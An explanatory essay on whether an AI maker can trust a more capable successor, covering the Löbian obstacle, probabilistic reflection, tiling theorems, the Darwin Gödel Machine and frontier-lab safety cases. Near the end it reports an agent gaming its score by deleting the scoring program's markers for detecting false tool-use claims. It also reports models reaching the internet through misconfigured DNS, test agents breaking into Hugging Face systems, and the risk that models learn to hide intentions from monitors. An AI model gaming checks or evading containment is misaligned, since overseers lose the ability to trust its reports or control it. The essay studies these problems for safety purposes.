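In the main example, the policy requires each change to be a *conservative extension*, which roughly means that everything that worked before must still give the same result. The language writes the operation first, so (+ 1 2) gives 3, while (2 3 4) would normally be an error because 2 isn't an operation. One proposal treats a number in first place as an instruction to multiply by it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. Everything that worked before, including (+ 1 2), still gives the same result, so a proof exists and the gate admits the proposal. A second proposal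 would double every numerical result, turning (+ 1 2) into 6, so no valid proof exists and the gate refuses it.

This policy protects old behaviour without testing whether new behaviour is good. It would presumably also allow a change that made (2 3 4) give 7, because the expression had no result before. That may be acceptable in a programming language, but a maker builds a more capable successor to get new behaviour, so the maker would need a policy for distinguishing good new behaviour from bad.

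The scheme avoids the Löbian obstacle because the Lean kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, never changes. Programs can alter the interpreters and the policies, but the kernel checks every proposal, so the system never has to prove that Lean is sound. The operating system that keeps its proof checker is similar in this respect.

A companion program, *climber*, also allows changes to the logic. It starts with a very weak system, T₀, which can do little more than reason with "if … then". A language model proposes new axioms, each with a Lean proof that it is true. People can add the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" this way, and the extended system then proves that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ itself can't prove.

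The systems in this chain get stronger instead of weaker, but the example is modest. T₀ can't do arithmetic and has no rules about what "T₀ proves P" means, so it fails to prove its own consistency for a much simpler reason than the one Gödel discovered. The project's documentation calls it a skeleton with one rung and lists the work needed to add more. Lean has to certify every rung that people add, and by Löb's theorem, unless Lean is inconsistent, it can't certify the axiom that whatever Lean proves is true.

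People therefore still have to trust the kernel without a proof from inside the system. Its design follows a principle from the 1970s, which Harrison explains using HOL. Programs of any complexity can search for proofs, but only a few simple functions can create a theorem. HOL has eight such basic rules. A mistake elsewhere in the program may prevent it from finding a proof, but can't make it produce a false theorem.

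Harrison admitted that this guarantee also depends on the programming language, which has to stop other code from creating theorems. One precaution is to record every step and have a separate, simpler program check the record. A British Ministry of Defence standard from 1991 suggested that such a checker might need only about ten pages of code. But even a small core can contain mistakes. When the computer scientist Joakim von Wright formalized HOL's notion of proof in HOL itself in 1994, the work uncovered a few errors and obscurities in the logical core.

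## Do agents that reason with probabilities escape the obstacle?

An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences can escape Löb's theorem. It can be sure that it assigns almost no probability to any particular contradiction, whereas an agent that relies on proofs can never establish that it won't prove one. But such an agent can still put off an important task forever. Recent theorems show agents trusting their own later decisions, but none covers a successor that is more capable than its maker.

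### Nearly exact beliefs about one's own probabilities

Tarski's result that a formal system can't define truth for its own sentences depends on the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. In a 2013 draft, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can nevertheless contain a function giving the probability of each of its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described this as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. The four authors thought we lose very little by settling for probabilities, because in practice we already have to treat most meaningful claims as more or less probable.

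A system that reasons with probabilities faces its own version of the liar paradox. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call this statement W, and suppose the system always knows its own probabilities exactly. Then it cannot consistently assign W any probability. If it assigns less than 30%, it is certain that W is true, so it should assign 100%. If it assigns 30% or more, it is certain that W is false, so it should assign 0%.

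The solution is to let the system know its probabilities only approximately. Writing P(φ) for the probability of a sentence φ, the new reflection principle is that for all fractions *a* and *b*:

**If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then the system is certain that *a* < P(φ) < *b*.**

Suppose P(W) is exactly 30%. The principle makes the system certain that P(W) is between 29% and 31%, between 29.99% and 30.01%, and so on. But it doesn't apply with 30% as an endpoint, because 30% is not less than 30%. The system can therefore remain unsure whether P(W) is slightly below 30%. It gives this claim a probability of 30%, the same as it gives W, because the two claims are equivalent.

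So the system can never be certain of the exact value. One reply in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post compared this to programming, where it is unwise to rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal. (On most computers, 0.1 + 0.2 is not quite 0.3.)

However, the approximation has a stranger consequence. Let H be the sentence "the probability of H is below 100%". If the system gave H less than 100%, it would be certain that it had done so, and therefore certain of H. So it has to give H 100%. It is then certain that H's probability is below 100%, but also certain that the gap is smaller than any positive fraction we can name. One divided by that gap would be larger than every ordinary whole number.

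The system's beliefs therefore fit only nonstandard models of arithmetic, such as those in which someone presses the button on a day whose number is larger than every ordinary number. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent distribution that obeys the reflection principle gives zero probability to the theories that describe only the ordinary numbers.

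The system also can't believe the reflection principle as a general law. It is certain that P(H) is below 100%. If it accepted the law, it would infer that it was certain of this, and so that P(H) was 100% after all. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents a result of this kind, in which the system obeys the principle and is coherent but can't give any positive probability to the claim that both are the case. For any particular sentence, it can still accept a version of the principle with a small margin of error. That is enough to check one case, but a maker who can't list its successor's choices needs a law that covers all of them.

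### Why no program can compute these probabilities

The proof that such probabilities exist resembles the method for setting a logical inductor's prices. For any assignment of probabilities, the reflection principle covers certain facts about that assignment, such as "P(W) is between 20% and 40%". Many other assignments give all these facts probability 1. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to cases like this, where each starting point leads to a set of results instead of a single one. It implies that some assignment belongs to its own set and therefore gives probability 1 to these facts about itself, but it doesn't provide a way to find that assignment.

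No program could calculate the probabilities even to within ten percentage points. If one could, the earlier program that prints whichever number a forecaster didn't predict would make its answer wrong. Answering 50% wouldn't avoid the error this time, because the printing program always stops. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves which number it prints, and a coherent system has to give that number a probability of 100%.

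A program can do something weaker, which is to keep revising its estimates forever so that each one converges to the right value. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes such a construction, partly by Sam Eisenstat. As with Demski's prior, nobody can tell how close an estimate is at a given time. The construction prevents the underlying theory from proving much about the probabilities, so that the reflection principle can hold. The post calls this method "technical and not fundamental".

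Even an agent that could look up the probabilities might use them badly. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a choice between £5 and a bet that pays £10 unless the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 10%" is true. That sentence gets a probability of exactly 10%, so the bet is worth £9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will take the £5, and believes that if it *did* take the bet, the sentence would probably be true. It therefore takes the £5. The reflection principle allows both beliefs because it doesn't limit what the agent believes about a choice it is certain not to make.

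*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* did not claim to overcome the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky wrote that doing so would require a computable version of the theory and a demonstration of an agent using it to modify itself.

### The step that breaks in Löb's theorem

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong tried to carry out the proof of Löb's theorem with "A is very probable" in place of "T proves A". The original proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P is true". To avoid confusion with probabilities, we can call the target sentence Q instead of P, and let L be equivalent to this:

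If L's probability is at least 95%, then Q.

We also assume the system trusts itself about Q, so it can prove "if Q's probability is at least 90%, then Q". If Löb's theorem still held, the system would have to prove Q.

The original proof relies on the fact that whenever T proves something, T also proves that it does. With probabilities, this is only approximately true. If L's probability is at least 96%, the system can be almost certain that it is above 95.9%, or 95.99%, but not that it is at least 96%. This small loss is harmless for most of the proof, and the system can still show:

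If L's probability is at least 96%, then Q.

Armstrong's argument also works for 95.1% and 95.0001%, but never for 95% itself. Because the threshold in L is exactly 95%, the proof stops just before it establishes L.

Armstrong also found a counterexample, so no other proof of the theorem can work either. Let Q be "5 + 4 is less than 8". The system can prove that Q is false. It can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 100%, and therefore that Q's probability is below 1%. This lets it prove "if Q's probability is at least 90%, then Q", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held here, the system could also prove Q, which it has already disproved.

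This helps the parent that wants to hand over control of the gas tank. A parent that relied on proofs in T couldn't rule out that its successor would find a proof that valve C was safe. Suppose instead that both agents use the same probabilities, and that the successor opens a valve only if the probability that opening it is safe is at least 99%. The parent is certain that the probability for valve C is below 1%, so it can conclude that the successor will leave C closed.

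Armstrong thought that identical probabilistic systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small error. Demski and colleagues point out that he didn't show that any agent would tile. The parent in his example also has a probability for every sentence its successor might consider, so the successor knows nothing that the parent doesn't.

### Why nobody presses the button

MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentioned a short technical report by Benja Fallenstein, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the report showed that the system of Christiano and his co-authors is subject to the procrastination paradox "in almost the same form" as proof-based systems.

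We can see why by giving the agents from the earlier example this system's probabilities. Each day's agent presses the button unless the probability that a later agent will press it is at least 99%. Suppose that on day 5 this probability is below 99%. Then:

1. The probability that someone presses after day 6 is also below 99%, because anyone who presses after day 6 also presses after day 5.
2. By the reflection principle, the system is certain of this.
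3. So the system is certain that the agent on day 6 will press the button.
4. So it is certain that someone will press after day 5, and the probability is 100%, not below 99%.

This is a contradiction, so on day 5 the probability is at least 99% and the agent waits. The same argument applies on every other day, and nobody ever presses the button.

The argument assumes only that each agent trusts the judgement of its successors. It doesn't use Löb's theorem or any other fact about proofs. Fallenstein and Soares took this as evidence that problems of self-reference would also affect agents that don't use formal proofs, and it is good evidence in the case of procrastination.

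They had also observed that the Löbian obstacle can be seen as the way ordinary set theory solves the paradox. An agent that can't trust its successor to press the button has to press it itself. Moving from proofs to probabilities removes both the obstacle and this protection against the paradox.

The same failure occurs with reflective oracles, a later idea derived from Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether the probability of a given output is above some threshold, for programs that use randomness and can themselves consult the oracle. It may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent has to press the button if the probability of a later press is below 1, and may do anything otherwise. The only consistent answer is that this probability is always 1, so every agent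 is free to wait.

Readers of that post doubted that this mattered. One pointed out that the paradox can't arise in a finite universe. Another thought it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite problems, since so many ways of reasoning fail on them. The best reply was that people immediately see that somebody has to press the button, even in the infinite case, so a theory that doesn't reach that conclusion leaves out something about how people reason.

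Fallenstein suggested it might help to require that sufficiently late actions make little difference to the agent's goal. Suppose the value of pressing the button falls by 10% a day. Pressing on day 100 is then worth less than 0.003% of pressing today, and pressing on a day later than every ordinary day is worth less than any fraction of today's value we can name, so the agent would have no reason to count on pressing then. But the restriction rules out some goals that people may have. One commenter asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted for ever.

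### Why a logical inductor trusts its later prices

Logical inductors avoid the computability problem because a program can compute their prices, even if slowly. They also come to trust the prices they will set later, which is their most relevant property here.

Suppose a share in some sentence costs 60p today, but the market's average estimate of next year's price is 70p. A trader can buy the share for 60p and sell someone a ticket for 70p that pays next year's price. Next year the trader sells the share and uses the money to pay the ticket holder. The trader makes 10p without taking any risk. If opportunities like this kept appearing, the trader could exploit the market, so in the long run today's price must match today's estimate of the later price.

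A related theorem concerns the probability the market assigns to a sentence on the condition that the sentence's later price is high. Suppose the market assigns a 40% probability to next year's price being above 90p. Today's price for "the sentence is true and next year's price is above 90p" must then be at least about 0.4 × 90p, or 36p. This means that today's probability for the sentence, given that next year's price is above 90p, is at least about 90%. The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, for example between 90p and 91p, to avoid paradoxes about sentences that refer to their own later prices.

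This is the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs in T, and a logical inductor has it without knowing what its later prices will be. But the later self is the same program after more calculation, with the same list of traders and the same source of theorems. The trader in the example makes a safe profit only because it can sell the share next year in the same market. It can't sell the share to a different reasoner with prices of its own, so the argument gives a logical inductor no automatic reason to trust that reasoner, even if it is much better at mathematics.

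A logical inductor could learn to trust another reasoner from its record, as Hardy learned to trust Ramanujan. But that would take a long series of predictions, and a maker may have to approve its successor before that record exists. The theorems are also about beliefs, not choices, so a later self with excellent beliefs but a different goal would satisfy them equally well.

### Trust as having no wish to interfere

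Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it doesn't prefer to do so. Whether an agent trusts another therefore depends on which modifications are available. A maker whose only option was to switch its successor off might leave it alone, but the same maker might want to change the successor's goals if it could.

The two agents can be the same agent at different times, in which case the agent tiles if it always trusts its later self. The definition also applies to people deciding whether to leave an AI system as it is. Conversely, an AI system that trusted people in this sense would not want to manipulate them, even if they were about to modify it.

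In their model, some of the agent's actions change what it will do later. Each of these actions has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to.

Their first theorem is about UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory that chooses a complete policy, a table giving an action for every possible observation, in a single step. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that how well the agent does depends only on its outward behaviour and not on the code that produces it. Any policy in which the agent modifies itself then has a counterpart with the same outward behaviour and no modifications. The two are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

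The authors found this unsatisfying because it doesn't obey the Vingean principle. The agent has already chosen what its later self will do in every situation, so there is no second decision for it to trust. There are also far too many possible policies for any real agent to compare. With twenty yes-or-no sensors and two possible actions, there are 2^(2²⁰) policies, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

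An agent using UDT 1.0, an earlier version of the theory, chooses only its action for the observation it has just made, and can be unsure what it will do in other situations. This is more realistic, but it can lead to bad coordination. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets £10 if it presses green both times, £5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will press red on the other occasion with probability *r*, pressing red is worth 5*r* pounds on average and pressing green is worth 10 × (1 − *r*). It will therefore press red whenever *r* is above 2/3, even though pressing green both times would be better.

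An agent that expects to make mistakes like this has a good reason to modify itself. The second theorem assumes that the agent doesn't expect to make them. Demski and his co-authors criticise their own result because the agent's trust comes from a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that its decisions are good, not from reasoning about how it makes them.

### Trusting a choice before making it

Theorem 3 comes closer to what a maker needs. Suppose that a UDT 1.0 agent has to do something now and will have to choose a valve later. One of its options now is to rewire itself so that it will open valve A. The proof shows in five steps that the agent has no reason to prefer this:

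1. Rewiring itself to open A is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself and then opening A anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions, made up of an ordinary action now and some choice of valve later.
3. The agent expects to do at least that well if it takes the best ordinary action now and later opens "whichever valve belongs to the best pair", even if it doesn't know which valve that is.
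4. It is certain that its usual way of deciding will select that valve.
5. It is certain that it will decide in its usual way.

The agent is therefore already certain that it will open the right valve, so making that assumption does not increase the value of the best ordinary action. The agent does no better by rewiring itself than by taking that action and leaving the later choice open.

The first step assumes a version of fairness that applies to individual actions, and the fourth assumes there are no coordination problems like the one with the two buttons. The theorem also assumes that each modification changes only one later choice and can't set off another modification. An earlier version of the theorem, given in an appendix, needed the stronger assumption that learning one of the agent's choices would never change which choice was best elsewhere. That assumption fails for the buttons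 even if the agent expects to press green, because learning that it had pressed red once would make red the better choice the other time.

Steps 3 to 5 describe the later action only as the result of a calculation, so the agent doesn't have to know what the action is. In this sense the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. It improves considerably on the first two theorems and on Armstrong's observation, because the agent's trust now comes partly from understanding how it decides.

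The weakest step is the third, which the authors call "Faith in Joint Argmax", where the argmax is the option with the highest value. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

A position with 30 legal moves shows the difficulty. Suppose the agent would give one move a 90% chance of winning and the others about 50% if it evaluated them all. Before doing so, it might reasonably expect "whatever move I end up choosing" to have about a 70% chance. Step 3 requires it to expect at least 90%. If its estimate is lower and it happens to notice the 90% move early, it will want to force its later self to play that move, even though its later self would have found it anyway.

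An agent can also meet the requirement by being overconfident. If it expected a 95% chance of winning from its own choice, step 3 would hold, but the agent would trust itself for a bad reason. An agent that understood its own errors might fail to meet the requirement. In the earlier Q-learning example, two actions were both worth 0, but the program's noisy estimates often made one of them look worth 1. An agent that had learned about this bias would expect 0 from following its own best estimate. But when it estimated that action's value directly, it would get 1, and it might rewire itself to take the action.

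The later self in Theorem 3 also uses the same prior beliefs and the same rule as the earlier one, so it isn't more capable. Greater ability should make step 3 easier to satisfy. Suppose a maker values each of two valves at 50, but knows that its successor will discover which one is worth 80 and which is worth 20. Leaving the choice to the successor is then worth 80. But the maker can count on this only if it already knows that the successor's estimates are accurate and that the successor shares its goal, which is what it was trying to establish.

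A proof-based parent that approved a successor would at least have shown that the tank would not burst, if its axioms were true, whereas the self-trust described by these theorems depends only on what the agent believes. An agent wrongly convinced that valve C was safe could trust itself completely and still burst the tank. The theorems also show only that the agent doesn't *strictly prefer* to modify itself, so it may still make a modification that looks exactly as good as leaving itself alone.

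Demski and his co-authors describe their results as mathematical sketches that are far from giving practical advice. They call the restrictions on self-modification severe, and think it should be possible to relax them but not remove them completely. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences. Their model also assumes that every modification works as intended.

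Demski and his co-authors mention one more weakness. Their agent has to estimate values that depend on its own estimates, and this self-reference can produce contradictions. The logic that Christiano and his co-authors described in 2013 could prevent them, but Demski and his co-authors say the improved theorem would still be somewhat unrealistic because no program can compute that logic.

### Attempts to do without the assumption

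Two months after *Understanding Trust*, the post *Working through a small tiling result* returned to formal proof. It suggests that an agent should prove that later safety proofs will exist. This approach avoids step 3 because the agent doesn't have to estimate how good its later choices will be, but it also loses the advantages of probabilities.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a direct response to Theorem 3, claims to remove the assumption in one of two ways. An agent that accepts a limited kind of optimality can rely on a condition it can check for itself, while an agent that aims for the best option overall has to explore its environment instead of assuming it already knows how good its best choice will be.

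Exploration is a natural way to replace unjustified confidence with evidence. But a maker can explore a successor only by running it, and it may not be able to undo that.

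## What does a proof leave out when the agent is a real machine?

Suppose researchers overcame the Löbian obstacle and a maker could prove that its successor was safe. The proof would still be about a mathematical description of the successor and its surroundings, so the real successor could do harm even if the proof was correct.

### A finite machine in a finite universe

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought that real machines avoid the obstacle simply because they are finite. Hibbard (2015) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the theorems of Gödel and Löb concern theories at least as strong as Peano Arithmetic, which describes infinitely many numbers. In a theory about only 0, 1 and 2, "every number has this property" just means that 0, 1 and 2 each have it. We can settle any statement by checking each number, so the theory is consistent and answers every question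 it can express.

Hibbard used a physical estimate that the universe can have no more than 2^(10¹²⁴) states over the next trillion years. Because that number is finite, listing every case would in principle settle any question about a successor. But making the list means working out what the successor would do in every situation, which the Vingean principle rules out.

Hibbard accepted that an agent might lack the resources for this and would have to search for shorter proofs instead. The maker then needs a reason to trust the proofs its successor will find. If the axioms describe a finite world correctly, people can see that these proofs are sound and so can't lead to contradictions. But by Hibbard's own account, a finite theory can't even express its own consistency, so the maker can't use that consistency as a step in its proof.

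### When a premise is false

Suppose the maker gets its proof some other way, and the successor will run a dam. The water overflows at a depth of 50 metres, and it takes a million cubic metres of water to raise the depth by one metre. The successor may use any method to decide how much water to release for generating electricity, but the last line of its program opens the gates fully whenever the depth is 49 metres or more.

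The maker assumes three things about the world:

1. The river brings in at most 400 cubic metres a second.
2. The gates take at most ten minutes to open, and then release 500 cubic metres a second.
3. The depth gauge is accurate.

While the gates open, at most 600 × 400 = 240,000 cubic metres flow in, which raises the water by 0.24 metres. After that, more water leaves than arrives. The maker has proved that the depth never passes 49.24 metres, whatever else the successor decides.

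Then a storm brings in 700 cubic metres a second. The water rises by up to 0.42 metres while the gates open. It keeps rising afterwards because inflow exceeds outflow by 200 cubic metres a second, and it can overflow within an hour of reaching 49 metres. The proof is still valid, but its first premise was false.

Hibbard concluded from problems like this that "logical certainty is an illusion" for agents that act in the world. To predict what it will observe, an agent has to assume how probable different environments are. Even to notice a pattern in its past observations, it has to assume that its memory is reliable, and physical memory can fail. He considered these assumptions arbitrary, so he thought proofs about the environment, unlike proofs in pure mathematics, were no more reliable than statistical calculations.

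A proof can still remove one source of error even if it leaves the others. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance of a worse storm than the maker assumed, a 0.1% chance that the gates jam and a 0.1% chance that the gauge is wrong. With the proof, the chance of an overflow is at most 0.7% a year. Without it, we have to add the chance of a mistake in the program. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the proof makes little difference. If it is 10%, as it might be for a successor that nobody fully understands, the proof removes most of the risk.

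The proof does nothing about the remaining 0.7%, though, so a maker that needs near-certainty needs near-certain premises too.

Hibbard also cited a 2014 critique by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, who argued that logical reasoning is far less efficient than reasoning with probabilities for systems that interact with the real world. Hibbard thought that requiring logical certainty would make an agent too inefficient to behave intelligently. This is a good objection to an agent that must prove something before every action, but it doesn't apply to the dam's successor, which can plan with probabilities and needs a proof only about the last line of its program.

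### When the specification is wrong

The statement that a program has to satisfy is its specification. For the dam, the specification is that the depth never reaches 50 metres.

Suppose there is no severe storm and all the maker's premises are true. Deeper water generates more electricity, so the successor keeps the depth just below 49 metres, the threshold at which the gates open fully. Ordinary rain then raises the water past that threshold. The gates release 500 cubic metres a second into a river that floods a campsite at 300, and the campers drown even though the successor has met its specification.

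The maker could add a requirement that the dam never releases more than 300 cubic metres a second. But if 400 are flowing in, the water will rise by a metre in less than three hours, so no program can guarantee both requirements in a long storm. The maker would discover this when trying to write the proof, whereas tests in mild weather might never reveal it. This is an advantage of formal specifications, but they only expose conflicts between requirements that somebody has written down.

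Omissions from a specification are more dangerous when the successor is more capable, because it can find more ways to satisfy the specification. Hibbard imagined a company that tells a powerful AI system to maximise profits. People given this instruction usually understand that they shouldn't kill or steal. The system would do either if it was profitable and it could avoid the legal consequences, because nobody had told it not to.

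Hibbard doubted that any set of rules could adequately describe human values, and wanted AI systems to learn them statistically from people instead. Such a system might take account of the campers without anyone mentioning them. But a proof that the successor scores well on a learned measure of human values is useful only if the measure is right, and the maker has no formal statement of what "right" means.

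### When part of the agent is a learned network

Someone reading an ordinary chess program can find the formula that scores positions and check its sign. A neural network has no such formula to check. It passes its input through many simple units whose connection strengths are set by training rather than by a programmer.

Suppose the dam's successor uses a camera and a neural network to look for people in the riverbed, and never makes a routine release while the network reports someone there. The maker can easily prove that the program follows this rule, but not that the network reports a person whenever one is there, because nobody knows how to define mathematically which patterns of pixels show a person. If the network fails to detect a child in dark clothes, the successor will follow the rule and open the gates.

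Researchers can prove more limited facts about a network, such as that small changes to one particular picture won't change its answer. Even this can be difficult. Consider a network with a single input, *x*, and two units:

score = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.5)

A positive score means "person". If *x* is between 1 and 2, the score is always 0.5. But a quick method that finds limits for each unit separately shows only that one output is between 1 and 2 and the other is between 0.5 and 1.5. The score is the difference between them, which could then be from −0.5 to 1.5, so the method can't rule out a negative score.

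An exact method can divide the problem into cases, according to which units output 0. With 100 units there may be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Better methods skip many of them, but modern networks have far more than 100 units.

Hibbard expected the difficulty to grow. The designers of a self-driving car could tell it to wait for a passing cyclist, because they had largely designed its model of the street. He thought future systems would learn models of the world too complex for people to understand, so designers couldn't build in such detailed safeguards.

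### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued for a form of proof that takes these limits into account. Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

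The guarantee is therefore explicitly conditional, and different people can examine its parts. For the dam, hydrologists could check the assumed inflow, and people who live by the river could comment on the specification. If the maker doesn't know how bad a storm could be, they can also make the world model more cautious by allowing any inflow up to 700 cubic metres a second. The old proof then fails, so the maker learns before any storm that the dam needs bigger gates.

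The verifier can also treat a neural network as a suggester, like the one in Fallenstein and Soares's design. It then checks each action the network proposes before the system carries it out, so it doesn't have to examine the network's internals.

Anthropic was more doubtful in its sketches of how developers might argue that an AI system is safe, calling it "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system". A defender of guaranteed safe AI can reply that its guarantees were only ever meant to hold relative to a world model. Anthropic wanted a clear, checkable argument, ideally one that put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A proof could provide such a limit if the world model includes probabilities.

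The main disagreement is then about whether anyone can write a good enough world model. This seems possible for a dam, but it is much harder for the artificial general, because the model would have to cover how the enemy, the civilians and the general's own side might respond. A model that specifies people's behavior in detail will often be wrong. But if it allows for any behavior, almost every order could end in disaster, and the verifier will approve nothing.

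By the end of 2025, some people who liked the proposal were focusing on narrower tasks, such as securing the software that confines an AI system. One promising example is NOVA, a hypervisor (a program that keeps several virtual computers separate on one machine). The company BlueRock proved NOVA correct and published the specifications and proofs.

According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access in September 2026 through misconfigured DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses. A proof that virtual computers stay separate would not have prevented this unless it also covered the DNS settings.

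### How much cheaper proofs would help

Writing proofs about software used to take experts so long that few projects attempted it. Language models can now do much of the work, and their mistakes matter less than in other tasks because a simple program checks every proof.

The 2025 Vericoding benchmark tested language models on 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically. The success rate was 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. On tasks that required only proofs in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

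Models did much worse when they also had to write the specification. In VerifyThisBench, they worked from a description in ordinary language and had to produce a specification, a program and a proof. Even strong models such as OpenAI's o3-mini passed less than 4% of the time. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to writing specifications. Newer models have probably improved on all these results.

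Even if a model passed every task, the dam's maker would still have most of its problems. Easier proofs don't make the estimate of the worst storm more accurate or show that the specification omits the campers. They help a little with the neural network, because the maker can prove more about the code around it, but they don't define what a person looks like.

Easily produced proofs could even make a bad specification harder to notice. A model that writes both the specification and the proof might prove that the *recorded* depth never reaches 50 metres, which would be true of a program that never recorded a number that high, whatever the actual depth. Someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it is what people wanted.

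### Replacing proofs with tests

We could also stop demanding proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool designed for one setup may confuse a programming agent in another, even if the tool seems certain to help. Their system rewrites its own code, like the original Gödel machine, but it uses scores on programming tasks instead of proofs to evaluate the results.

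It starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that gives the model tools and a way of working. The language model never changes. In each round, the system does the following:

1. It picks an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has a chance.
2. That agent examines records of its own attempts at the tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
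3. The resulting agent attempts ten tasks, and then more if it does well.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The archive lets the system recover from bad changes. In the lineage of the best agent for one benchmark, scores fell below the parent's in rounds 4 and 56, but later agents did better than all their predecessors.

After 80 rounds, the best agents had much higher scores than the first one:

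| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks from real Python projects | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Most of the changes were sensible, such as editing individual lines instead of replacing whole files, or making several attempts and choosing the best. They also helped with a newer language model and on another benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues switched the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent's code scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best agent's scored 59.5%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which that run had not used, about twice the first agent's score.

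The Polyglot results also show a weakness of selecting agents by tests. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about the same on both. The best agent's drop is probably partly due to the search picking the highest of many noisy scores, the same source of error as in Q-learning.

An agent can also cheat. In a separate experiment, the system tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the scoring program used to detect these false claims. The score was a specification, and the agent satisfied it without doing what its designers wanted, so replacing proofs with tests doesn't avoid the problem of the campers.

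Testing is a good way to find improvements but a poor way to rule out rare disasters. By the earlier rule of thumb, an agent that passed 200 independent tasks without a failure could still fail about 1.5% of the time. That rate is acceptable in the experiments, which ran in isolated environments with time limits and where a failure meant a program that didn't work, but it would not be acceptable for a change that nobody could undo.

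The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't change how it picks parents and maintains its archive, much as Amin's scheme keeps the proof checker fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents relaxes this restriction and can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure is closer to what a maker needs to know, but the system can calculate it only after running some of the descendants.

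### Safety cases

Companies that train AI models already have to decide whether to create more capable ones. Without a proof, they can offer a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can be catastrophic have long used such arguments.

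A safety case can include proofs. The dam's safety case might combine the proof about the gates with rainfall records that support the assumed inflow, inspections of the gauge, and test results for the camera network. A reviewer could then see that the argument was no stronger than the rainfall records, even if the proof was sound.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

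In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways that the company's existing evaluations did not capture. The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The proposed argument has three parts:

- **Alignment training** should make a model less likely to misbehave. Developers remove tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
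- **Containment** should limit the damage if a model misbehaves anyway. Developers repeatedly attack their own isolated environments to find gaps.
- **Monitoring** should detect misbehaviour in time to stop it. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

Training a model can interfere with monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a recommendation that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training might teach the model to hide bad intentions instead of giving them up, and monitors would lose a way to detect them.

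The guidelines also give people several chances to reject the argument. According to another Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from a different team looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing all affected runs. It had already stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the DNS incident.

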